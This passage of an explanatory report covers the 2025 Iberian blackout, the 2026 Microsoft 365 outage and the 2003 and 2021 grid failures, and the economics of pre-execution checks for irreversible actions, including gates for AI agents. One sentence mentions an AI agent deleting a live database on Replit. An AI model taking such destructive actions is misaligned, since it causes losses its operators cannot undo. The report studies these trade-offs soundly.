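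Over the next minute, several plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), and demand on local networks appeared to rise by 317 MW, possibly because rooftop solar panels were disconnecting. The large losses then came within seconds of one another. The times below come from ENTSO-E and Modern Power Systems (2025), a trade magazine that covered the panel's earlier factual report.

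| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts | More plants, in a continuing cascade |
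| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | Alternating-current lines to Morocco and then France disconnect | The cascade continues |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the Iberian system collapses | All remaining supply |

Each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants. Many of the lost plants had been absorbing reactive power until they disconnected. Without their output, the lines also carried less current and so supplied more reactive power. ENTSO-E describes a further effect in local networks, where high voltage caused small solar units to disconnect and appliances to draw more power. These networks then took more power from the transmission grid, which changed the flows again and reduced the load on some of its lines even further.

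In a small invented example of such a process, four plants disconnect at 435, 436, 437 and 438 kV, and a disturbance raises the grid voltage to 435 kV. If each disconnection adds 0.5 kV, the voltage settles at 435.5 kV after the first plant disconnects, and the other three stay connected. If each adds 1.5 kV, the first raises the voltage to 436.5 kV, which disconnects the second plant. That raises the voltage to 438 kV, which disconnects the last two. The cascade continues as long as each increase is enough to reach the next plant's threshold. Weak voltage control makes the increases larger, and a narrow margin makes the first threshold easier to reach.

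Disconnecting at high voltage is a sound rule for a single plant, because excess voltage can ruin insulation and electronics, and losing one plant normally has little effect on the rest of the grid. But the rule depends on other equipment to hold the voltage down after the plant disconnects, and on 28 April too little equipment was able to do so.

Some of the settings were also wrong. T&D World reports that the panel found protection at some plants set below the required voltage limits, and at least ten disconnections that did not comply with the requirements. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, though the relay that acted was measuring the 220 kV side. The panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips that followed, so it is unknown how much generation was lost because of bad settings and how much because reasonable rules were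 applied in the wrong conditions.

Load shedding, the last automatic defence, is the clearer case of a good rule in the wrong conditions. Its relays disconnect customers when frequency falls, which indicates a shortage of power. Frequency in Iberia did fall, and the relays worked as designed. But the generators were disconnecting because the voltage was too high. Disconnecting customers eased the shortage but pushed the voltage up further, because it took current off the lines and removed equipment that absorbs reactive power.

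How much harm this did is uncertain. A Spanish government statement reproduced in WattClarity's *News Release on the blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* suggested that load shedding may have contributed to the rise in voltage. ENTSO-E says only that it was "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature". The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said the defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. The operator had an interest in saying so, but the panel's finding supports its claim. ENTSO-E now recommends redesigning defence plans to handle fast changes in voltage.

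Sources disagree more about why the voltage was so poorly controlled. Renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed *power factor*, so they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to the power they produced. A plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, regardless of the voltage. Conventional plants had to follow a reactive-power target only 75 per cent of the time, and ENTSO-E found that some fell short. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and plants that fell short faced no financial consequence. The research institute EPRI adds that Spain had suffered persistent overvoltage, with frequent disconnections even in normal operation, and considers these signs of a wider weakness. Solar and renewable associations quoted by pv Europe object that renewable plants were not legally permitted to help control voltage at the time. Spain changed that procedure on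 12 June 2025. ENTSO-E names no single cause and assigns no liability.

Spain and Portugal lost their entire loads, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, according to Digital Substation (2026). Operators brought in power from France and Morocco and used hydroelectric stations for a black start. Power was fully restored at 00:22 on 29 April in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain, just under 12 hours and about 15 and a half hours after the collapse, according to pv Europe. The cascade from Granada onwards had taken 27 seconds, so Spain's recovery took roughly 2,000 times as long.

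Operators were able to restore the grid, and power returned at four in the morning, but the people affected by the outage could not recover the day they had lost. The Sun (Malaysia) (2025) describes paralysed cities and people stranded on trains across both countries.

### Microsoft 365: moving the burden onto what remains

The Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026 caused no physical damage, and engineers eventually restored the service. This makes it a useful case for distinguishing the temporary loss of a service from the loss of what people would have done with it.

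Users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, connect through gateway servers, which receive requests and pass them on. If a gateway server stops responding, software redirects its users to others. This is the right response to an isolated failure, and users normally notice nothing. When many servers fail together, however, redirection causes trouble because it adds their load to the servers that remain. If a fraction *f* of the servers is out and the software spreads the same total load evenly over the rest, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − *f*) times its earlier load. That is 1.16 times with 14 per cent of servers out, twice with half out, and five times with 80 per cent out.

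Before the outage, 14 per cent really was out because of an unrelated problem the previous day. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), said that this had no effect on its own because the service had spare capacity. It mattered in combination with a software defect. In July, Microsoft had sent the gateways a fix that could, under certain loads, make many tasks queue for the same internal resource until the machine stopped responding. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the queueing was worse on newer machines with more cores.

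An automatic action exposed the defect. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, software moved traffic for Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online. Such moves are routine and help keep services available. Nothing visibly went wrong for about 15 hours. Then American usage reached its daily peak, servers began to fail, and the software redirected their users to other servers, which had the same defect and now had more work.

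More than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Lamanna's summary applies that figure to the whole gateway, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which covers Microsoft's final report to customers, applies it to servers in North America. Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of separate units to keep a failure in one from spreading. Lamanna said that this isolation failed because of "a separate issue" that he did not describe, so the outage's global reach is still not fully explained.

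Engineers took about three hours to diagnose the problem, concluding at 19:20 UTC that they had a shortage of working servers rather than a surge in traffic. They could not reverse the software change with Microsoft's usual methods, which were built for recent changes, because this one was months old. They had to write an update that returned the code to its earlier state. To apply it, they took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and put it back.

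IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that servers that returned early failed again, overloaded by waiting requests. This closely resembles cold load pickup on an electrical feeder, and the remedy was similar. Engineers treated large groups of servers together and restored traffic gradually. Teams and other services that could switch to another gateway recovered earlier, but Exchange Online could not switch.

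The worst of the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, and Microsoft declared the incident over at 04:15 on 14 November. When a mail system cannot deliver a message, it keeps trying for a set time before giving up. Microsoft extended that time from 24 to 48 hours during the outage, and El Cronista reports that no business messages were found to be permanently lost. Operators rarely lengthen *D* while still working to shorten *R*. Microsoft could do so because stored messages are not damaged by waiting.

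IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations and that the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including cancer referrals. A Toronto hospital network declared an infrastructure emergency, and courts and government offices in several countries had trouble working. Many of these losses were compensable, since a hospital can reschedule an operation, but a delayed cancer referral may not be. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, put the total cost at about $7 billion. Any such figure is a rough guess, because people later did much of the work they could not do that day.

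Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and change how traffic moves when servers fail, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Both measures would limit how much work one failure can push onto the remaining servers.

### Where the error lay and when the loss became permanent

| Incident | Main error | When the outcome stopped being recoverable | What people restored | What they could not restore |
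|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrimack Valley | Measurement: the reading came from a main that was no longer in use | At most 14 minutes after the pressure began to rise | Electricity within three days, most gas service within three months | A life and at least five homes |
| Iberia | Rule: disconnecting plants and customers raised the voltage further | About 21 seconds after the first large trip | The whole transmission grid, in under 16 hours | The afternoon and evening |
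| Microsoft 365 | Interaction: redirected work overloaded healthy servers | At a different time for each user | The service in about a day, and the stored email | Working hours and some medical care |

The categories overlap. No single plant's relay could have blacked out Iberia, so that failure was also an interaction. Microsoft's servers also had a defect, and a badly planned construction project led to the false reading in Massachusetts. The labels are still useful because they show what would have had to change to prevent each failure. Sensing lines on the right main would have prevented the Massachusetts explosions, even with the same regulators and the same rule. Perfect voltage measurements would have done little for Spain, where a relay made matters worse by acting on an accurate reading. At Microsoft, redirecting users was harmless until too many servers needed it at once.

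"Recoverable" also means something different in each row. In Massachusetts, the deadline for recovery was when a house burned. In Iberia, it was the moment after which nobody could prevent the grid's collapse, although the grid was later restored. Modern Power Systems, following the panel's account, places the three large trips "before the point of no return", which puts that point at about 12:33:18. The Microsoft outage had no single deadline. Its losses accumulated hour by hour, and each became final when an appointment or a court session passed.

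No AI agent caused any of these incidents. The gas regulators were self-adjusting valves, and the causes ENTSO-E lists involve voltage control, protection settings and operating practice. Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). AI agents have made destructive mistakes elsewhere, such as deleting a live database on the coding platform Replit, but these three cases are evidence about conventional automation. An agent that opened the same valve or disconnected the same plant would produce the same physical result, but these incidents provide no evidence of how often an agent would do so.

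In all three cases, the best time to intervene came before anyone could see a fault. The gas company had nearly two years to move the sensing lines. Even on the last afternoon, until the crew cut the pipe, they could probably have restored a true reading by reopening the valves on the link between the mains. Microsoft had 15 hours between the Teams transfer and the first failures. Spanish operators had a few minutes after the second set of swings to reconnect their reactors, but at 12:32 the voltage was still within limits, below 420 kV. Once the Granada transformer tripped, they had 21 seconds.

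## How does irreversibility change the choice between acting and checking?

Checking the gas crew's last step or the transfer of Teams traffic would have been a very small burden compared with the losses that followed. But operators carry out thousands of such routine steps, nearly all harmless, and checks take time and sometimes block good commands. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often commands are wrong, how much loss remains after people have repaired what they can, and how much harm the delay causes.

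### The break-even loss

Suppose an operator can either send a command straight to the equipment or put it through a pre-execution check first. The choice involves six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the command is wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong commands that the check catches.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong command that nobody can recover.
- *f* is the false-block rate, the share of right commands that the check rejects.
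- *B* is the benefit lost when the check rejects a right command.
- *D* is the cost of the delay, which every checked command incurs. (In the earlier sections *D* was a deadline. Here it is a sum of money.)

Without the check, the command is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average. With the check, it is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *D*. The second figure is higher when:

*p* · *d* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B* + *D*

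The left side is the average loss that the check prevents, and the right side is the average loss from false blocks and delay. The formula assumes that catching a wrong command causes no loss beyond the delay.

Suppose one command in 100 is wrong, and a check catches 90 per cent of the wrong commands but also blocks 2 per cent of the right ones. Each false block costs $50,000, and the check delays every command at a cost of $1,000. The check then costs an average of $1,990 per command, made up of $990 in false blocks and $1,000 in delay. If running a wrong command causes a loss of *L*, the check saves an average of 0.9 per cent of *L* per command, so it pays for itself only if *L* is above about $221,000.

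| Unrecoverable loss *L* | Cost of delay *D* | Average loss prevented | Average cost of the check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $180 | $1,990 | Act at once |
| $20 million | $1,000 | $180,000 | $1,990 | Check |
| $20 million | $250,000 | $180,000 | $250,990 | Act at once |

The larger loss is realistic, since the badly timed breaker closing of December 2020 cost about $16 million.

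Irreversibility affects the formula only through *L*. If a crew can repair the damage from one wrong command for $20,000 but can't repair any of the damage from another, only the second justifies the check, even if both cause the same alarm. Even a permanent $20 million loss doesn't justify a check if waiting is expensive enough.

A faster check, such as the AI review of switching lists in Shenzhen, reduces *D*. If the cost of delay were proportional to time, shortening a 30-minute check to ten seconds would reduce that cost from $250,000 to about $1,400, and the answer in the last row would change back to "check". This assumes that the faster check catches as many errors as the slower one.

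### Estimating the loss

*L* is hard to estimate because it depends on what people can do after the action. Zhai and colleagues sort AI agents' actions into classes and assign a cost to each. Undoing a reversible action usually costs little. If an action can only be compensated for, no later planning can avoid the cost of compensation. An irreversible action can't be compensated for, so *L* is the whole harm. On a power grid, *L* also includes the harm done during restoration, even for a reversible action.

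The first wrong step may also limit what operators can do next. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that AI agents should decline to act when they are unsure, measures the harm of a wrong action by everything that follows from it. If an operator starts a switching sequence by opening the wrong breaker, the harm includes losing any later options that depended on that breaker, such as a second supply route for a hospital.

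Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, warns that when damage rises steeply beyond some threshold, the damage at the average outcome can differ greatly from the average damage. Suppose a hospital's batteries last 30 minutes, and restoring power takes 10 minutes nine times in ten and 110 minutes otherwise. The average is 20 minutes, which looks safe, but the batteries run out in one case in ten, and *L* has to include the loss from that case.

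Researchers have recently built similar calculations into gates for AI agents. The gate in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) lets an action proceed only if its expected loss is below a set limit and no greater than the cost of abstaining. It also requires the probability of a loss above that limit to be very small. This second test can block an action that passes the first. For example, an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $20 million loss has an expected loss of $2,000. It passes the first test if the loss limit and the cost of abstaining are both $5,000, but it fails the second if the gate allows at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of a loss above $5,000.

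*CASEL* (2026), by contrast, uses a gate that multiplies the estimated probability of error by a severity score and rules out immediate execution if the product is above a threshold. The score already includes the cost of rolling the action back, so multiplying it by the action's reversibility class as well would risk counting irreversibility twice. The class instead determines what the agent may do when immediate execution is ruled out. For example, it may rehearse a reversible change in an isolated copy of the system, or ask a person to approve an irreversible one.

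### The value of waiting

A check is a short wait that brings information. Economists worked out the value of such waits in the 1970s while studying the destruction of natural areas. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a planner who can develop land now or later but can never undo the development. If the planner will learn more about the land's value in the meantime, waiting has an extra benefit because both options are still available when the information arrives. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

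The same reasoning applies to a battery operator who can sell the stored energy this afternoon. If the evening is mild, the sale gains $10,000. If it is cold, the operator will need the energy, and the sale loses $6,000. Mild and cold evenings are equally likely. A better forecast arrives in an hour, and waiting for it costs $1,000.

| Choice | Mild evening | Cold evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
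| Sell now | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Wait, learn which evening is coming, and sell only if it is mild | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Sell now, and undo the sale if the evening is cold, at a total cost of 1 | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and sell anyway | 9 | −7 | 1 |

Waiting for the forecast is better than an irreversible sale, but a sale that the operator can cheaply undo is better than waiting. Waiting without learning anything is the worst choice. The break-even formula gives the same ranking. The forecast acts as a perfect check, with *p* = 0.5, *d* = 1 and *f* = 0. If the sale is irreversible, *L* is 6 and the forecast prevents an average loss of 3, which is more than the delay costs. If the operator can undo the sale, *L* is 1 and the forecast prevents an average loss of 0.5, which is less than the delay costs.

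Economists call the benefit of the information *quasi-option value*, and they measure it in two ways. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, subtract the value of waiting without the information from the value of waiting with it, which gives 4 − 1 = 3 here. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, instead subtracts the value of the best immediate commitment, which gives 4 − 2 = 2. The first figure is the value of the information, and the second is that value minus the loss from delay.

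Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper because the economist A. M. Freeman had confused the value of the information with the net benefit of waiting. Under their definition, the value of the information is always positive, but the net benefit of waiting may not be. If waiting for the forecast cost 4 instead of 1, the forecast would still be worth 3, but waiting would yield an average of only 1, and the operator should sell at once. Arrow and Fisher had said the same in 1974, arguing that irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting and that the decision maker then weighs that lower benefit against the costs as usual.

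An AI system that maximises expected value can account for the benefit of waiting if waiting is one of its choices. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that such systems will systematically undervalue the ability to wait, because they treat each decision as a single calculation. That is true of a system that considers only "sell" and "don't sell". But every figure in the battery table is an expected value, and the calculation favours waiting once that option is included. OECD likewise notes that its decision rule still relies on expected values throughout. A designer can therefore correct the error by adding "wait and find out" to an agent's choices, with realistic estimates of what the agent would lose by waiting and what it would learn.

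Pindyck adds that irreversibility matters only when there is uncertainty. An operator who knows exactly what a command will do, and still prefers its outcome, has no reason to wait. He also credits the economist Ben Bernanke with the "bad-news principle" that the value of waiting comes from the outcomes the decision maker would regret and could not correct. In the battery example, raising the gain on a mild evening from 10 to 20 increases the value of selling now and the value of waiting equally, so waiting is still ahead by 2. Raising the loss on a cold evening from 6 to 12 puts waiting ahead by 5.

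These results are simplest for all-or-nothing choices, such as opening a breaker. Many dispatch decisions instead set an amount, which makes the effect of learning less predictable. Pindyck reports that in a model by Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), the effect of uncertainty depends on how strongly people feel about larger and smaller losses. He also cites a model by Kelly and Kolstad in which the prospect of learning can justify higher emissions now, because a larger disturbance reveals more about the system.

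There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that it justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than how the forest itself was valued. In a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, Corrigan and colleagues found that giving up a year of learning offset more than 75 per cent of what people would otherwise pay. Neither result applies directly to a control room, but the forest study suggests that an operator should get *L* roughly right before refining the value of waiting.

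### Rare losses and frequent commands

Suppose software carries out 10,000 actions a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a permanent loss. If the actions are independent, the probability that none causes a loss is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90.5 per cent. The probability of at least one loss is therefore about 9.5 per cent over a year and 63 per cent over ten years. A check that catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions reduces these probabilities to about 1 per cent and 9.5 per cent.

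The cost of checking also accumulates. At the earlier figures, each check costs about $2,000, so checking every action costs $20 million a year and prevents an average of 0.09 losses. Checking every action is therefore worthwhile only if each loss exceeds about $222 million. An operator who expects each loss to be $20 million would be better off accepting the 63 per cent risk than paying for this check.

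An operator can make checking worthwhile at that scale by using a cheaper check or by checking fewer actions. If an automatic test costs $50 in delay and wrongly blocks one correct command in 1,000, it costs about $100 per action, and the break-even loss falls to about $11 million. If all the danger lies in 100 of the 10,000 actions, and the operator can tell which, checking only those actions with the original check costs $200,000 a year and is worthwhile once the loss exceeds about $2.2 million.

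The actions may not be independent. Microsoft's servers all had the same defect, so they failed together. If harmful actions always occurred in groups of 100, with the same average number per year, the annual probability of any loss would drop from 9.5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but each event would bring 100 losses. A utility with one spare transformer can recover from a single failure as soon as it installs the spare, but after 100 failures most of its customers might wait years for replacements. *L* is then much larger per failure, and a long record without accidents is poor evidence of safety.

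Wear can also accumulate across actions. Gollier and colleagues study risks where the damage depends on accumulated exposure, as with asbestos, and fatigue in a generator shaft builds up similarly. Pindyck describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which pollution may trigger a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe doesn't depend on pollution, restraint achieves nothing, and the best policy is to pollute more now. If the risk rises steeply with accumulated pollution, restraint can delay the catastrophe. Checks on rough connections are therefore worth more than they appear from a record of single events. In a related model by Tsur and Zemel, the catastrophe comes at a fixed but unknown level of pollution, and the best policy keeps the total within a set range. An operator who doesn't know how much fatigue a shaft has left has a similar reason to limit further shocks.

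### Objections to a general preference for caution

A simple policy could be to delay every irreversible action until more is known. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a version of this principle for environmental regulation, in which people pay a premium to freeze the present situation and keep their options open while they acquire new information. The principle is harder to apply to infrastructure, though Sunstein argues that it makes sense in many settings.

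The word "irreversible" may cover too much. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. If a minute without power counted, the policy would cover every breaker operation that disconnects someone. He distinguishes irreversibility as a loss of flexibility, which economists measure, from irreversibility as a distinctive kind of harm. The clearest example of the second in infrastructure is a death. An operator can put a monetary value on a death and include it in *L*, but many people would reject that, and the result would depend heavily on the value chosen. A separate limit on the probability of serious harm, like the second test in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, avoids the need for a monetary value. But someone still has to choose the limit, and a limit of zero would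 prevent almost any action on a live grid.

Operators also rarely know the probabilities, which matters more in some cases than in others. With a loss of $20 million and a delay that costs $1,000, the check pays for itself as long as more than about one command in 9,000 is wrong. The original estimate of one in 100 could be 90 times too high without changing the decision. If the delay costs $250,000, the break-even error rate is about 1.4 per cent, so an operator who can't tell 1 per cent from 2 per cent can't tell whether to check. The formula still helps because it shows that *p* is the number worth measuring. *d* and *f* matter too, and engineers can estimate them by testing the gate.

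Some theorists do without probabilities and choose the option with the best worst case. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* applies this rule to irreversible decisions and finds results similar to the standard ones, but with important quantitative differences. Under this rule, the battery operator should never sell, because selling now can lose 6 and waiting for the forecast can lose 1, while never selling loses nothing. This caution gives up an average gain of 4. The rule doesn't always lead to inaction, though. If never selling could lose 20 because the grid needs the energy this afternoon, the operator should act.

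The estimate of *L* can also be unreliable, because anyone can justify any check by imagining a large enough disaster. Pindyck found this problem in research on climate policy, where studies that allowed for catastrophe tended to recommend stricter action but had largely assumed the catastrophes rather than inferring them from evidence. For infrastructure, the evidence is better for single machines, whose repair bills and replacement times are on record. NERC found that power plants other than large batteries are very rarely lost for good, which is a reason not to assign every trip command a catastrophic *L*.

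Another objection is that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, as the OECD notes. The last row of the battery table is an example. Delay also gains nothing when a check repeats the same faulty reading, as the second gas regulator at Winthrop Avenue did. For that kind of error *d* is close to zero, so a check adds delay with almost no benefit and may make people overconfident.

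*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that many delays are not real options. A delay is a real option only if the right to act later is credible, the possible loss from keeping that right is bounded, and there will be a meaningful decision to make later. An operator waiting for a forecast while a transformer slowly warms may meet all three conditions. If another company could take the last available reserve in the meantime, the right to act later isn't credible.

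Sometimes the only way to get the information is to act. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of oil exploration, where a company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. They agree that this strengthens the case for some development. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, goes further and shows that the usual case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms. Automatic reclosing controls present a similar problem. Often the only way to find out whether a fault on a line has cleared is to reconnect the line, and waiting longer would provide no more information.

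Fisher and Hanemann point out that if a little development reveals most of what there is to know, the best choice may be to develop only a little. An operator who is unsure how much power a cold feeder will draw can reconnect one section and measure it before connecting the rest. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* likewise treats a pilot as a separate choice from committing or waiting, because a pilot costs money but teaches the company something that waiting would not. This approach fails when even the smallest step is irreversible. For example, an operator can't partly close a breaker to test whether two systems are in step.

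The most serious difficulty is that inaction can be irreversible too. Pindyck identifies two opposing irreversibilities in environmental policy. Pollution may cause permanent damage, which favours acting early, but money spent on preventing it cannot be recovered, which favours waiting. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives an example in which society can spend $2 billion now to stop a source of pollution, or wait ten years and then decide. By then it will know whether each ton in the environment causes $10 or $30 of harm a year, which are equally likely at the outset. Spending the money now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion compared with never acting, so a conventional analysis would recommend it.

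Pindyck then compares acting now with waiting. Acting now gives up the chance to save the $2 billion if the pollution turns out to be less harmful, while waiting allows more pollution to build up.

| Case | Cost of acting now instead of waiting | Benefit of acting now instead of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent of the pollution disappears each year | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
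| 1 per cent disappears each year, so the damage lasts longer | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| 2 per cent disappears, but the future harm is either $0 or $40 a ton | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

The second row differs from the first only in how long the damage lasts, which is enough to reverse the decision. The third row has the same average harm as the first but more uncertainty, which strengthens the case for waiting. Here the spending is the commitment that society might regret, most of all if the pollution turned out to be harmless.

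Operators of a failing grid face the same conflict and have only minutes to resolve it, as in Texas in February 2021, when they cut off customers to prevent a collapse. Both disconnecting people and waiting to confirm that it is necessary can cause permanent harm. In the break-even formula, *D* then includes the probability that the delay causes a permanent loss, multiplied by the size of that loss. The $250,000 delay in the first example equals a 1.25 per cent chance of losing $20 million. In that example, one command in 100 is wrong and the check catches 90 per cent of those, so the check has a 0.9 per cent chance of preventing a $20 million loss. If the two possible losses are the same size, the operator should act without the check once the chance that delay causes the loss exceeds about 0.9 per cent.

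## When is delay the irreversible mistake?

A check on an urgent command helps only if it leaves time to carry the command out. Someone or something has to detect the problem, check the proposed response and operate the equipment before the *point of no return*, after which no available action can prevent the permanent loss:

detection time + checking time + actuation time < time to the point of no return

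Suppose an overloaded line will fail in ten minutes. Operators take two minutes to notice, and disconnecting enough customers to relieve the line takes another five. That leaves at most three minutes to check the command. If the check takes four, the line fails even if the check approves the right command. If noticing the overload and disconnecting customers took eleven minutes, the line would fail even without a check. The response in Merrimack Valley was also too slow for skipping a check to help, because houses were on fire before a technician could reach the right regulator station.

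### Less than a second to respond

When a large power station disconnects, the remaining generators at first supply the missing power from the energy stored in their spinning rotors. The rotors slow down and the grid's frequency falls. The initial rate of fall is:

d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ · Δ*P* / (2*HS*)

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the missing power and *S* is the combined rating of the generators. The inertia constant *H* is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply power *S*, so *HS* is the stored energy. The 2 appears because a rotor's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1 per cent fall in speed releases about 2 per cent of the energy.

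If a 60 Hz grid with an inertia constant (*H*) of 4 seconds loses 10 per cent of its supply, frequency falls by 60 × 0.1 / (2 × 4) = 0.75 Hz per second. At that rate, it reaches 59.3 Hz, a common threshold for automatic load shedding, in about 0.93 seconds.

| Supply lost | *H* | Rate of fall | Time to 59.3 Hz | Time to 57.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 4 s | 0.15 Hz per second | 4.7 s | 16.7 s |
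| 10 per cent | 4 s | 0.75 Hz per second | 0.93 s | 3.3 s |
| 10 per cent | 2 s | 1.5 Hz per second | 0.47 s | 1.7 s |
| 25 per cent | 4 s | 1.88 Hz per second | 0.37 s | 1.3 s |

These figures ignore two effects that slow the fall in frequency. Governors raise a generator's output as it slows, and many motors draw less power at a lower frequency. After a small loss, these effects may stop the fall well above 59.3 Hz. But governors need seconds to have much effect, and after a large loss the frequency may reach 59.3 Hz before then.

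No person can approve load shedding in 0.93 seconds, and the AI review of switching lists in Shenzhen, which takes ten-odd seconds, would also be far too slow. Grids therefore use *underfrequency load shedding*, in which relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect preselected customers in steps, without human approval. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry into a blackout across north-eastern North America, describes the usual arrangement. The first step generally comes at 59.3 Hz and the last just above 57.5 Hz, the frequency at which generators disconnect to avoid damage. Together the steps can disconnect at least 25 to 30 per cent of the load.

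In the 10 per cent example, a first step that disconnects 5 per cent of the load roughly halves the rate of fall, and a second step of the same size stops it. Without these steps, generators would start to disconnect after about 3.3 seconds, and each disconnection would make frequency fall faster. During the 2003 blackout, frequency around Detroit at one point fell by 2 Hz per second, faster than any rate in the table.

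### Cleveland and Akron, 2003: load shedding that never came

The operators in Ohio had much longer than a second to respond. Control-room alarms failed at FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron, at 14:14 on 14 August 2003, and its operators didn't realise for more than an hour. From 15:05, three of its 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and disconnected. The power they had carried moved to smaller lines, which overheated, sagged and began to fail at 15:39. Neighbouring companies and a nuclear plant phoned to report trouble, but the operators thought the cause was in someone else's network. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that it looked as if they were losing the system.

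The last chance to prevent the wider blackout came about 20 minutes later. At 16:05:57 another large line, Sammis–Star, disconnected under the extra load, and within seven minutes the failure had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The blackout cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load.

The investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have reduced the load on the Sammis–Star line from 120 to 101 per cent of its rating and raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8 to 95.9 per cent of normal. They concluded in one chapter that this could have averted the blackout and in another, more cautiously, that it "might have prevented" it. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for disconnecting demand and didn't try to do it by hand.

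The 1,500 MW is about 2.4 per cent of the load eventually lost. If every megawatt counts equally and stays off for the same time, by the previous section's rule, shedding was worthwhile once the chance of a full cascade passed 2.4 per cent. The chance was probably far higher by 15:45, but this is easier to see afterwards. The operators had no working alarms and had not run the software that tests for the next failure, so they had little basis for estimating the chance of a cascade.

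Shedding load would also have been slow. FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers remotely, and its written plan, intended for energy shortages, relied on calling staff out to operate switches. The load operators needed to shed grew rapidly with each line that failed, so waiting for more certainty meant they would have to shed more.

Underfrequency relays could not have helped, because the grid had enough power at that stage. The problem was low voltage and overloaded lines. Another scheme, *undervoltage load shedding*, disconnects customers when the local voltage stays below a threshold for several seconds. The threshold is usually around 89 to 92 per cent of normal, so the 90.8 per cent at Star was low enough to trigger many of these schemes. Disconnecting customers raises the voltage, which would have helped in Ohio but made matters worse in Spain in 2025.

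The underfrequency relays acted only after the region had broken into separate pieces with too little generation. They disconnected 10,648 MW of demand in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario, among other places. By then power and voltage were swinging so violently that even perfectly balancing supply and demand at any one moment would probably not have stabilised the area.

### Texas, 2021: shedding with minutes left

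In February 2021 operators in Texas shed load in time, but people still suffered permanent losses. Extreme cold disabled some power stations and cut the gas supply to others. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, could import only just over 1,000 MW from its neighbours. The timeline below comes from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC.

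| Time on 15 February | Event | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | Operators order the first 1,000 MW of load shedding | 59.944 Hz |
| 1:26 a.m. | Frequency recovers briefly | 60.001 Hz |
| 1:45 a.m. | After more plants fail, operators raise the total to 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz |
| 1:50 a.m. | Operators raise the total to 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz |
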